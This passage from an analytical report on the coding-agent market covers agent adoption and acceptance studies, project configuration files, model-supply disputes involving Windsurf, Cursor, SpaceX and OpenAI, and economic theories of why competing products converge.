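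The averages in the middle column largely remove this effect, because each type of task counts equally, however often an agent attempted it. Codex still leads by a wide margin. Its rate varied little between task types, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and reached 92% for documentation. Cursor and Claude Code are one point apart, a difference much too small to rank them, and Copilot is more than 20 points behind both.

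Codex's lead may be better explained by who decides which attempts are submitted and merged. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit their work under the account of the developer who started them. That developer can discard a bad attempt before any pull request exists, and in her own project she can also merge the good ones herself. Copilot's agent takes an issue and opens the pull request on its own, so more of its failures become public.

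The sample sizes fit this explanation. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 Codex pull requests in AIDev's subset of popular repositories. Only 2,002 of them, or 9%, remained after *Comparing AI Coding Agents* restricted the data to reviewed work under certain licences, compared with 47% for Devin and 44% for Copilot. Most Codex pull requests in the subset were probably never reviewed by a second person. Among those that were, Codex's lead over Cursor shrank to about 3 points.

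The agents also worked mostly in different repositories. Only 8.3% of the 2,807 repositories in that subset received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. Comparing Codex with Devin therefore mostly means comparing the projects that used them, and some maintainers accept nearly every pull request while others are strict. A fairer test would compare agents within the same repository on the same type of task, but that leaves only about 230 repositories.

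Finally, the subset ends on 30 July 2025. In the reviewed sample, Devin's record covers 32 weeks starting in December 2024, while Codex's covers 12 weeks starting in May 2025, so Devin's average includes versions built on older models. All five agents have since changed their models and harnesses but kept their names. The acceptance rates show that people used the agents differently in 2025, but they are weak evidence that one product wrote better code than another, and even weaker evidence about the products on sale now.

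### Traces of agents in GitHub projects

Romain Robbes and four colleagues look for signs of agent use in pull requests, agents' instruction files, and commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as author or co-author. Their method shows how much of any adoption figure is inferred rather than observed.

*Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects and found files used by coding agents in 10% of them. Another 2% had no such files but were configured to keep them out of version control, which suggests that a developer kept them privately. A sample of commits from the remaining projects indicated that 11.5% of those projects contained work signed by an agent, which brought the lower estimate of agent use to 22% of all projects. The higher estimate, 29%, corrects for unsigned work. Only 61% of the projects with agent files had any signed commits, so the researchers assumed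 that agent use went unsigned at the same rate in the other projects and scaled up the 11.5% to match.

| Projects | Date of count | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing projects | October 2025 | 15% | 19% |
| Existing projects | February 2026 | 22% | 29% |
| Existing projects | April 2026 | 26% | 33% |
| Projects created after August 2025 | April 2026 | 72% | 76% |

The October figures come from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and the April figures come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). The new projects had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within a few months of their creation. Agents make that pace easier to reach, so agent use is probably more common in this sample than among new projects in general.

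Claude Code was the most common product in both groups. It was only slightly ahead of Copilot in the older projects but about three times as common as Copilot in the newer ones, where Codex was probably second. We would expect this pattern if switching products took effort. A new project can start with whatever its developers currently prefer, while an older one may keep Copilot because its files and its developers' habits are already in place. But the two groups also do different work. Many of the newer projects are tools for AI agents, and their developers may prefer different products.

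Project counts also don't measure how many people use agents. One developer in the newer sample had created 110 projects with traces of agents, more than Microsoft had.

Some commits written by agents carry no trace of them, because Claude Code users can turn off its signature, and OpenCode and Pi may not sign commits at all. Robbes and colleagues found indirect evidence that such commits are common. The median commit that appeared to be human added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. They consider such a jump in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of the unsigned commits. A ranking of products by their traces will therefore favour those that sign by default. It also leaves out private repositories, where companies keep most of their code.

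### Project files and the cost of switching

A team that has written instructions, hooks and permissions for one agent may have to redo that work for another. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues searched for such configuration in more than 32,000 established open-source projects in February 2026 (*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, 2026). They found files for Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI or Codex in 2,926 projects, or 2,853 after removing copied dependencies, empty files and other false matches.

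Of these projects, 70.6% had configuration for one tool, 10.3% for two and 1.8% for three or more. The other 17.3% had only an AGENTS.md file, which several agents can read. These figures are compatible with surveys in which many developers use more than one product, because a developer may use a second agent without adding any files for it, especially as Copilot also reads the files written for Claude Code and Gemini.

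Agent configuration was also fragmented. Galster and colleagues identified eight ways to configure an agent, and none of the five tools supported all of them. Files in Cursor's own rules format appeared in 73% of the projects that used Cursor. Copilot projects rarely went beyond a file of instructions, while Claude Code projects used the widest range of features.

Developers seldom used the advanced features that vendors have been copying from one another. Only 158 of the 2,853 projects defined a skill and 131 defined a subagent, although all five tools supported skills. Of the skills, 85.5% were plain text with no scripts or other extra files. Skills were still new in February, and developers can keep them on their own machines, where a search of repositories won't find them. Still, two products that differ in how they handle subagents would have seemed much the same to developers on most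 of these projects.

Instruction files were far more common, appearing in 91% of the projects, and a shared format, AGENTS.md, has spread among them. Of the projects with such files, 46% had a CLAUDE.md, 39.5% an AGENTS.md and 36% a Copilot file. Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md at the time, so in 301 cases developers used a CLAUDE.md that did little more than point the agent to AGENTS.md. A team that does this maintains one set of instructions, plus a line or two for Claude Code.

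Most of what these files contain should transfer easily between agents. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files and found that 76% covered test procedures, 71% implementation details and 68% the project's architecture. These are mostly facts about the project, which stay true whichever agent reads them. A shared filename saves little work at first, since copying a file to a new name takes seconds. It helps more later, because developers keep adding to the files and separate copies would soon differ.

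Developers might also lose little by leaving their instruction files behind. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that these files did not generally raise success rates and added more than 20% to the cost of running the model. Galster and colleagues cite an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which an AGENTS.md file reduced running time and token use. The two studies' results conflict on cost, but neither showed that the files made an agent much better at finishing tasks.

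Shared formats have therefore made it easier to run several agents on one project, but there is little sign that they caused the recent switching. Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md in February, yet it was already the most common tool in Galster and colleagues' sample, and JetBrains found that its share more than doubled between January and midyear. Codex, which does read AGENTS.md, also grew quickly. The files probably never made switching much harder for a typical open-source project. A company that has written its own hooks, permission rules and connections to internal systems would have much more to redo, and its repositories are usually private.

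## Acquisitions and disputes over model supply

Most developers can switch coding agents fairly easily, but a tool maker can't easily replace the models its product runs on. In 2025 and 2026 this dependence contributed to takeovers, supply disputes and a rush by tool makers to train their own models. These events help show whether model developers and tool makers are moving into each other's business. If the two groups had fully converged, they would sell the same things and neither would need anything essential from the other.

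### Moves in both directions

Model developers have moved into tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all selling agents by mid-2025. Elon Musk's xAI followed with a terminal agent called Grok Build. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) dates the launch to 14 May 2026 and describes it as an attempt to catch up with Claude. xAI offered the agent as an early beta to subscribers to its chatbot or to the top tier of X, according to the company's *Introducing Grok Build*.

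Model developers mostly looked to other companies for full editors. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reports that OpenAI was an early investor in Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and once tried to buy it. OpenAI then tried to buy Windsurf. Google licensed Windsurf's technology before releasing Antigravity, and SpaceX bought Cursor. Anthropic has no editor of its own and supplies extensions for other companies' editors.

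Tool makers moved in the other direction and trained their own models. Windsurf released its first SWE models in May 2025. On 29 October 2025, Cursor released Composer, and Cognition, which by then owned Windsurf, released SWE-1.5. Both firms emphasised speed. Cursor soon claimed that few other language models produced more code than its own, Bort (2025) reported in *Why Cursor's CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won't crush his startup*. Code volume is a weak measure of independence from model suppliers, because a model that completes lines as people type can produce a lot of code while a supplier's model does the harder work.

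Later versions of both series started from open-weight models made by Moonshot. According to Amplifying, Cursor says that more than 85% of Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is its own work. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures computing time, staff effort or something else.

### Windsurf in 2025

In May 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf's users relied heavily on Claude. On 3 June, the company's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to find capacity from other companies that hosted the models, and users could also connect their own Anthropic accounts.

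That week, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers it expected to keep. These reasons are compatible, since a company with too little capacity has to turn some customers away, and one about to join a rival is an obvious choice.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. Its exclusive right to negotiate expired on 11 July, and reporters attributed the deal's failure to a disagreement with Microsoft. Microsoft had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, which might have extended to Windsurf's. The same day, Google hired Mohan, the co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Three days later, Cognition bought the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and the remaining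 staff. Cognition then announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again.

Windsurf helped two other firms expand. Google launched Antigravity four months later. Cognition, which until then had sold a cloud agent, gained an editor and a line of models. In June 2026 it renamed the editor Devin Desktop, putting both products under one name. OpenAI acquired nothing from Windsurf and continued to build its own tools.

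Claude's return to Windsurf suggests that Anthropic had objected to OpenAI as the prospective owner. Windsurf competed with Claude Code before, during and after the restriction, and Cognition sold its own agent, but in July OpenAI was no longer about to own Windsurf.

Windsurf released the first of its SWE models weeks before Anthropic restricted supply, so the restriction can't have prompted the project, though it gave Cognition a good reason to continue it.

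### Cursor's dependence on its rivals

Cursor's founders began work at the end of 2022 on the premise that all software would eventually "flow through models", as its chief executive, Michael Truell, said in an interview with Anthropic. Anthropic published the interview to advertise Claude's role in Cursor, even though Cursor competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code.

Cursor was at a disadvantage because its supplier, Anthropic, had lower costs. As an invented example, suppose a month of one developer's work uses tokens that Anthropic sells for $50 but can produce for $20. Cursor has to pay $50, less any discount, on top of its own expenses such as salaries. Anthropic could sell the same work through Claude Code for $30 and still make money. Dotan reported in August 2025 that Cursor was running up huge bills with Anthropic.

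Model suppliers also depended on the tool makers. Amplifying cites a report that Cursor at one point accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. Palazzolo observed in *The Power of Defaults* that tool makers were suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held their prices steady, but that the two companies were also courting the tool makers. A product with millions of users can send a lot of business to its default model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, Truell praised it on the livestream, and Cursor offered the model that day.

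Claude Code's growth weakened Cursor's position. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion, according to Amplifying. On 5 January, Truell had called a company-wide meeting, which one employee described as an "emergency" meeting. He told staff that Cursor needed to build its own model and cancelled unnecessary meetings to make time for it. Cursor's own model, Composer, was already two months old, so the meeting is better understood as a decision to speed up that work, although The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings* presents it as the moment Cursor changed course.

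### SpaceX's purchase

Cursor needed more computing power than it had to train a stronger model. In April 2026 it agreed to develop AI with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February and has since renamed that business SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), SpaceX would supply computing power from its Colossus data centres and either invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion later in the year.

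The two companies began combining their products before the sale. On 1 June, xAI added Cursor's Composer 2.5 to its terminal agent, Grok Build (Hisokawa (2026), *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market*). SpaceX announced on 16 June that it would buy Cursor. On 8 July, the companies released their jointly trained model, Grok 4.5, in both Cursor and Grok Build (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

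SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and paid entirely in shares. Cursor said it wanted access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", the chips used to train and run models, so that it could build models that were stronger and cheaper to run (Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). SpaceX wanted to strengthen its AI business, which had entered the coding market late.

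SpaceX paid about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025, but Cursor's sales had also grown quickly. Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue in the 48 days between the purchase and the end of September, according to a filing cited in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is roughly $4.6 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion a year that Cursor announced in November. At that rate, SpaceX paid about thirteen times annual revenue. Cursor had an established harness and many professional users, which xAI's three-month-old agent could not match.

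### OpenAI's notice

On 28 August, two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. As examples of past conduct, it said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

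OpenAI did not complain about Cursor's own behaviour and praised its team. It said it was cancelling at that point because their contract allowed cancellation only for a limited period after Cursor changed ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract permitted, but said it would not supply new models, including its forthcoming Astra, during the notice period.

Truell played down the effect, saying that OpenAI's models made up roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the two teams were still talking, but he complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (The State of AI). Beam AI, which sells AI agents, collected other responses. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the decision came down to trust. Tom Brown of Anthropic called Cursor a trusted partner and said Anthropic was expanding its capacity to run Claude in Cursor. Musk said, "I couldn't care less."

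Cursor had an interest in making the loss sound small, and the 5% figure is an average over all users, which can hide a minority who used OpenAI's models for nearly everything. Forkast objected that such users would have had to rebuild their working habits. However, they could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own OpenAI account key and paying OpenAI's standard prices. The figure is also weak evidence of how good OpenAI's models were, because Cursor decides which model a new user sees first.

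Competition between Codex and Cursor does not by itself explain OpenAI's decision to end the contract. The research firm IDC (2026) wrote in September that the decision would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models. But OpenAI had supplied Cursor for sixteen months after launching Codex, and for ten months after Cursor released Composer. The change was that Cursor now had an owner that trained frontier models, had admitted to distilling OpenAI's, and belonged to someone who was suing OpenAI.

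These three explanations are hard to separate. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, and later sued it, and the suit failed in May 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treated the notice as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If a different model developer had bought Cursor, the result might have been the same notice or a quiet change to the contract.

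A coding tool doesn't always lose its model supply when a rival of the supplier buys it. Anthropic restricted Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it, but promised Cursor more capacity after SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, even though SpaceX also sells models that compete with Claude. In 2026, Anthropic had more to lose by cutting off Cursor than it had with Windsurf. IDC describes an alliance between Anthropic and SpaceX that involves computing power as well as distribution, and The State of AI calls Anthropic a supplier, customer and tenant at once.

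### One name for two products

From May until 30 November 2026, the name "Grok Build" meant only xAI's terminal agent. In August, SpaceX told Cursor's staff that it would probably drop the Cursor name, according to PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On 30 November, it renamed Cursor's desktop app Grok Build and made the older terminal agent its companion, as Faisal explains in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026).

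The terminal agent's switch to Cursor's harness suggests that SpaceX judged that harness better than the one xAI had written. The switch meant giving up a large codebase, which had about 845,000 lines when xAI published it in July, according to Amplifying.

SpaceX also rewrote the window for managing agents so that it no longer depends on the internals of VS Code. The terminal version can import a user's Claude Code settings and continue conversations begun in Claude Code or Codex. This made it easier for users to switch from rivals' tools, though SpaceX still needed those rivals' models.

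### The reversal

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access without naming a new one, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had said in August it would withhold.

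OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams and said the agreement placed stronger protections on how its models and their outputs could be used. Those protections fit its original complaint, since a company worried about distillation would ask for limits on the use of outputs. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason, saying the deal would bring Astra to more developers and businesses. Musk still owned SpaceX, so his ownership had not made supply impossible.

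IDC's reasoning looks weaker after the reversal. If keeping OpenAI's models out of a rival harness had been a large advantage for Codex, OpenAI would have had less reason to give it up within about three months. The episode still hurt Cursor's customers, who couldn't count on having OpenAI's models during that time and got no new ones.

### Subscriptions inside other firms' tools

Model developers have also restricted what individual subscribers can do. Software companies and developers can pay Anthropic for each token they use through its programming interface, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance. For heavy users, that allowance would cost far more than the fee at per-token prices. In 2025, some makers of other harnesses, including OpenCode, let subscribers sign in with their Claude accounts and use their allowance outside Claude Code.

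In January 2026, Anthropic blocked tools that imitated Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said these tools created unusual traffic without the diagnostic data Anthropic normally receives, so the company could not easily help users who ran into limits or lost their accounts. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance in OpenClaw and similar tools, though they could still pay separately for that use. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used such tools.

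In February, Google took similar action against people who used their Antigravity accounts through OpenClaw. Mohan, who had faced such a decision at Windsurf eight months earlier, said that a surge in this traffic had made the service worse for other users. OpenAI instead allowed ChatGPT subscribers to use their plans in OpenCode.

The cost argument is plausible, because a flat fee only works if most people use less than their full allowance, and an assistant like OpenClaw can run all day unattended. Harnesses also differ in how well they reuse text that the provider has already processed, so the same allowance can cost the provider more in one tool than in another. But the restrictions also gave Anthropic's own harness a price advantage unrelated to its quality. Subscribers who preferred to use Claude in OpenCode's harness had to pay token prices. OpenAI chose a different policy, perhaps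 because it had more to gain from attracting dissatisfied Claude users.

### What the two groups still need from each other

The table shows how far six firms had moved by December 2026. It includes GitHub because GitHub sells a leading agent, although its parent company, Microsoft, does much more than make tools.

| Firm | First coding agent | Source of its own coding models | Other firms' models in its main agent |
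|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, February 2025 | Trains them from scratch | No |
| OpenAI | Codex, April 2025 | Trains them from scratch | Only by custom setup |
| Google | Jules, May 2025 | Trains them from scratch | Yes |
| SpaceX | Original Grok Build, May 2026 | Trains Grok; Composer builds on Moonshot's models | Yes |
| Cognition | Devin, March 2024 | Further trains a Moonshot model | Yes |
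| GitHub | Copilot's agent mode, February 2025 | Adapts an OpenAI model | Yes |

The second column is the strongest evidence of business convergence, since firms that used to sell only models to toolmakers now sell tools too. The third column shows that toolmakers have moved into models much less completely. No independent toolmaker in the table trains a frontier model from scratch. Cursor came closest, first using SpaceX's computers and then as part of SpaceX.

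A merger can also make an industry look more uniform even if no independent firm has changed its business. In August 2026, a company that mainly made models and another that mainly made a tool became one company that did both. tbreak describes the coding market as three vertically integrated stacks, meaning firms that own everything from the model to the tool. That description leaves out much of the market, including Cognition and OpenCode, which remain independent and offer several firms' models.

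SpaceX owns data centres, frontier models and a popular harness, but it worked to keep Claude, Gemini and GPT in its product. Its customers evidently still want models from more than one developer. Google also offers its rivals' models in Antigravity, even though it has a good model of its own.

Reporters notice disputes and takeovers, but a model developer doesn't announce that it has renewed a contract with a small tool maker, so a list of famous cases will overstate how often supply breaks down. Both disputes described here involved OpenAI, as the prospective buyer of Windsurf and as a supplier to Cursor. Windsurf regained access to the models after about six weeks, and the Cursor dispute ended before any shutoff.

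Open-weight models have nonetheless given tool makers some protection against losing their supply. Moonshot can't take back the weights that Cursor and Cognition have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could withdraw capacity from Windsurf in under a week. But Moonshot could still withhold its next model, and both firms would then have to keep improving an ageing one, pay for a complete training run or find another supplier.

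## Economic theories of convergence and the precedent of the IDE

Economists and sociologists had several explanations for why rivals often end up selling similar products long before coding agents existed. Depending on which is right, makers of coding agents should design for the average user, compete on cost until most of them fail, copy the most admired product, or have their products absorbed into larger bundles. The history of the IDE gives a rough idea of how long this takes.

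### Two shops on one street

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) models two merchants selling the same goods to customers spread evenly along a line, such as a town's main street. Customers care only about the price and the cost of getting the goods home.

Suppose a street is 100 steps long and has 100 customers, with shops at steps 20 and 80 that charge the same price. Everyone goes to the nearer shop, so the customers split at step 50 and each shop serves 50. If the first shop moves to step 60, the split moves to step 70 and the first shop serves 70. The customers at the far left now have a longer walk, but the first shop keeps them because the other is still farther away. The second shop can then move to step 59 and win everyone to its left. If the owners keep leapfrogging, both shops end up in the middle with 50 customers each, as at the start. The customers are worse off, because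 some must now walk 50 steps. With shops at steps 25 and 75, nobody would walk more than 25.

In Hotelling's model, distance can represent any difference between products. His example was cider, with sweetness in place of location. He concluded that buyers everywhere face "an excessive sameness", and he expected a newcomer to offer something very close to an existing product, with a small change that most buyers would consider an improvement. He saw the same tendency towards the middle in the platforms of the Republican and Democratic parties.

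For coding agents, Hotelling's line could run from close supervision in an editor to unattended work in the cloud. His reasoning implies that products at either end should move toward the middle, and the release dates are consistent with this. Cursor and Copilot began in the editor and added cloud agents, while Cognition began in the cloud and bought an editor.

Unlike a shop that moves from step 20 to step 60, Cursor kept its old position, the editor, when it added a cloud agent. Hotelling allowed for sellers with several positions and still expected the outermost ones to approach the cluster. In software, adding a position costs little compared with opening a second shop, so rivals may become alike by each covering the whole line. In that case, a programmer who liked the old product can keep using it, so Hotelling's complaint that customers have to walk farther doesn't apply.

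His formulas also show that both merchants earn more when transport is expensive, because each can then charge nearby customers more. Transport costs in the model represent any reason a buyer has to prefer one seller, so makers of coding agents should want to preserve such reasons. Anthropic's limits on using Claude subscriptions in other harnesses are consistent with this. Codex's ability to import Claude Code sessions is not, because it makes switching easier, although a firm with fewer users may gain more by attracting a rival's customers than it loses by making it easier for its own to leave.

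### When price competition pushes sellers apart

The leapfrogging example holds prices fixed, but Hotelling let the merchants choose them. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse found in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979) that his conclusion fails when merchants choose their prices.

Suppose transport costs $1 a step, the goods cost nothing to make, and everyone buys one item whatever the price. With shops at 20 and 80, both owners settle on $100. Each earns $5,000 from 50 customers, and neither can earn more by changing only their own price. To win every customer on the street, one shop would have to undercut the other by more than the $60 it costs to travel between them. It would then make 100 sales at just under $40, which bring in less than $4,000.

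With the shops at 60 and 80, undercutting takes a much smaller price cut. Suppose both charge $50. The second shop has 30 customers and earns $1,500. If it lowers its price to just under $30, even people beside the first shop save money by travelling the extra 20 steps, so it serves all 100 customers and earns almost $3,000. The first shop then has to cut its own price. Eventually prices get so low that one owner does better by raising the price again and serving only the customers on that side of the street. No pair of prices is stable, so nobody can say what a shop would earn by moving there. For shops placed symmetrically, d'Aspremont and colleagues showed that stable prices exist only if each shop is at least 25 steps from the centre.

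In *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition* (1987), Pitchik and Osborne confirmed that stable prices exist for only a limited set of locations, and noted that William Vickrey had made the same point in 1964. *Hotelling was Right* (2013) reopened the debate by arguing that Pitchik and Osborne had altered one of Hotelling's assumptions.

D'Aspremont and colleagues then let the cost of transport rise with the square of the distance, so a customer dislikes a large mismatch much more than a small one. With this one change, stable prices exist for every pair of separate locations. The table applies their formulas to the street, with a transport cost of one cent times the square of the distance.

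| First shop | Second shop | First shop's price | First shop's customers | First shop's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | $60.00 | 50 | $3,000 |
| 60 | 80 | $22.67 | about 57 | $1,284 |
| 0 | 80 | $74.67 | about 47 | $3,484 |
| 0 | 100 | $100.00 | 50 | $5,000 |

A shop that moves to step 60 still attracts more customers, but the price falls so far that its earnings drop by more than half. It earns more by moving away from its rival, even though it loses a few customers, so the two shops end up at opposite ends of the street.

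Whether sellers converge thus depends on how freely prices can move. If custom holds the price of a basic plan at $20, a firm selling a coding agent is like the shop in the first example and gains by moving towards its rival's customers. But firms can still compete by giving subscribers more usage for the same $20, which is effectively a price cut, though outsiders can't compare the usage allowances.

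D'Aspremont and colleagues' result also gives makers a reason to keep some differences while copying one another's features. For example, Anthropic's subscription limits reduce the number of customers a cheaper harness can win. Kiro's written specifications may serve a similar purpose for Amazon.

### Dominant designs and shake-outs

William Abernathy and James Utterback studied the period when firms, unlike Hotelling's merchants, don't yet know what to sell. In a 1978 article, they proposed that an industry starts in a "fluid" phase, with varied products and uncertain buyers, and ends in a "specific" phase, in which a few firms make standard goods as cheaply as they can. A dominant design emerges in between. Utterback reprints their summary of the phases in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. The table shortens part of that summary and adds the position of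 coding agents at the end of 2026.

| | Fluid | Transitional | Specific | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis of competition | Performance | Variety of products | Cost | Performance and, increasingly, cost per task |
| Products | Diverse, often custom-made | At least one stable design | Mostly standard | A common basic loop, with varied safety controls and memory |
| Competitors | Few, with unstable shares | Many, declining after a dominant design | Few, with stable shares | Dozens, with unstable shares |
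| Ownership of suppliers or parts | Slight | Growing | Extensive | Growing |

Most of the last column matches the transitional phase. Claude Code's rapid growth in JetBrains' surveys would be very unusual in a settled industry.

The American car industry shows what Abernathy and Utterback would expect next. Firms began entering in 1894, and there were 75 by 1923. Over the next two years 23 left or merged, and by 1930 the total had fallen to 35. Another 20 left during the Depression. Utterback says four or five firms typically survive, along with some small ones that serve specialised buyers and have little room to grow.

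No such wave of exits has clearly begun among coding agents. Windsurf and Cursor lost their independence, which Utterback would count as two exits, but both products are still on sale under new names. xAI entered the market as late as May 2026. Published counts use different definitions, so they can't show whether the total has peaked.

The theory is also weak on timing. Utterback describes Ford's Model T of 1909 as a dominant design, yet the number of car makers kept rising for another fourteen years. Even if the simple loop around a model is the dominant design for coding agents, it doesn't follow that most makers will fail soon.

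The predicted shift towards cost is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. Once a dominant design emerges, firms are supposed to work on making the same product more cheaply. Between 1909 and 1955, for example, incremental changes cut the price of a 60-watt light bulb from $1.60 to $0.20 and the labour needed to make it from 3 minutes to 0.18 minutes. SpaceX and Cursor gave cheaper models as one reason for their merger, and testers now publish the cost of each task. But Qwen Code's later releases used more tokens without performing significantly better, whereas a firm trying to cut costs would want them to use fewer.

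The theory is more accurate about ownership. Utterback expects surviving assemblers to start making their own components and surviving component makers to start assembling finished products. If the model is the component and the coding agent is the finished product, both have happened. Cursor and Cognition have started making their own models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have started making coding agents.

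In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (1990), Anderson and Tushman turned this one-way path into a cycle. A breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which rival versions compete until one becomes standard. Small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They tested the idea on about nine decades of cement and glass making and on minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Where patents were not a significant factor, a single standard generally followed. The first version of the breakthrough never became the standard, and the design that did was behind the best technology of its day.

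Devin fits the finding about first versions. It introduced the unattended cloud agent, but by the end of 2025 the usual product combined a terminal, an editor and the cloud. It is unclear whether this common design is behind the best available. More elaborate designs exist, such as agents that search a tree of possible edits, but they haven't proved better with current models.

Anderson and Tushman also expected newcomers to set the standard when a breakthrough makes existing skills obsolete, and established firms to set it when the breakthrough builds on those skills. Coding agents fall between the two cases. Anthropic was new to developer tools, and rivals copied its hook names and skills format. But the editors are still largely based on VS Code, which is made by Microsoft, a seller of programming tools since the 1970s.

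The two pairs of researchers appear to disagree about when most progress happens. Abernathy and Utterback, in extracts printed in Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), attribute more than half of the eventual economic gain in several established industries to the many minor improvements that follow a major innovation. Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress came during eras of ferment. Both can be right, since a small saving on a product that sells in the millions is worth a lot of money even if it is a minor technical advance. Harness work alone fits Anderson and Tushman's finding, because a year of changes to Claude Code's harness barely affected its test results with a given model. But models keep improving, and one that needed a different kind of harness could start a new era of ferment.

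### Copying the leader when nobody knows what works

Sociologists have explained similarity in a way that doesn't depend on the shared design being good. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), observed that organisations in an established field become more alike even as they try to change. They described three causes. Organisations yield to pressure from those they depend on, such as governments or large customers. When they are unsure what works, they imitate others that seem successful. Staff with shared training and professional networks also bring similar ideas to different employers.

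The theory concerns organisations more than products, but each cause has a plausible counterpart among coding agents. Large companies can require the same security features from every vendor. Codex's copied hook names are a clear case of imitation. As for shared networks, Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers moved to Google, and engineers at many firms could read Anthropic's published advice.

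If uncertainty drives the imitation, firms should copy features before anyone has shown that they help. Subagents and skills partly fit this pattern, since vendors adopted both quickly although few open-source projects had defined either by February 2026. But a firm may reasonably add a feature to win customers who insist on it or to make switching easier, so quick adoption doesn't prove the copying was pointless. Evidence of DiMaggio and Powell's mechanism would have to come from the firms' engineers, or from internal tests that a firm ran before deciding to copy.

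DiMaggio and Powell's theory also conflicts with Rombaut's explanation of the source code. Rombaut expects agents to differ where nobody knows the best answer, whereas DiMaggio and Powell expect imitation there. Methods for shortening a long conversation are a good test, because no method has proved clearly best. They vary widely overall but are more alike among popular products. Commercial teams may imitate one another, while researchers avoid doing so because their careers depend on originality. DiMaggio and Powell's theory would then hold for commercial teams, and Rombaut's explanation for researchers.

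In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) objects that thirty years of research on how institutions become similar had neglected cases where they grew apart. Anyone who looks only for copied features will miss changes like Mistral and OpenAI moving away from the shared rule against committing code unless asked.

### Absorbing the product next door

The fourth theory, from *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne; working paper 2007, revised 2010, journal version 2011), explains how firms that began in different businesses come to sell the same thing. It concerns platforms, which are products through which groups of users deal with one another. A new platform must usually be dramatically better to displace an old one, because people prefer to be where others already are. A firm with its own large platform can avoid this requirement by "envelopment", which means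 adding a version of a neighbour's product to its platform and selling the two together.

In 1998 RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming audio and video software. Microsoft included its own media player in Windows and the matching server software in its operating system for businesses. Microsoft's player had no major advantage, but most of Real's users already had Windows, and Real quickly lost its lead.

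The same tactic could work for coding agents. In an invented example, a developer pays $20 a month for a chatbot. The chatbot's maker also sells a coding agent that is worth $30 a month to her, and a tool maker sells one that is worth $45. If each agent costs $20 a month, she buys the tool maker's, because she gains $25 from it and only $10 from the other. Then the chatbot's maker adds its agent to her existing plan at no extra charge. The tool maker's agent would now give her only $15 more value for another $20, so she doesn't buy it, even though it is still the better product and its price hasn't changed.

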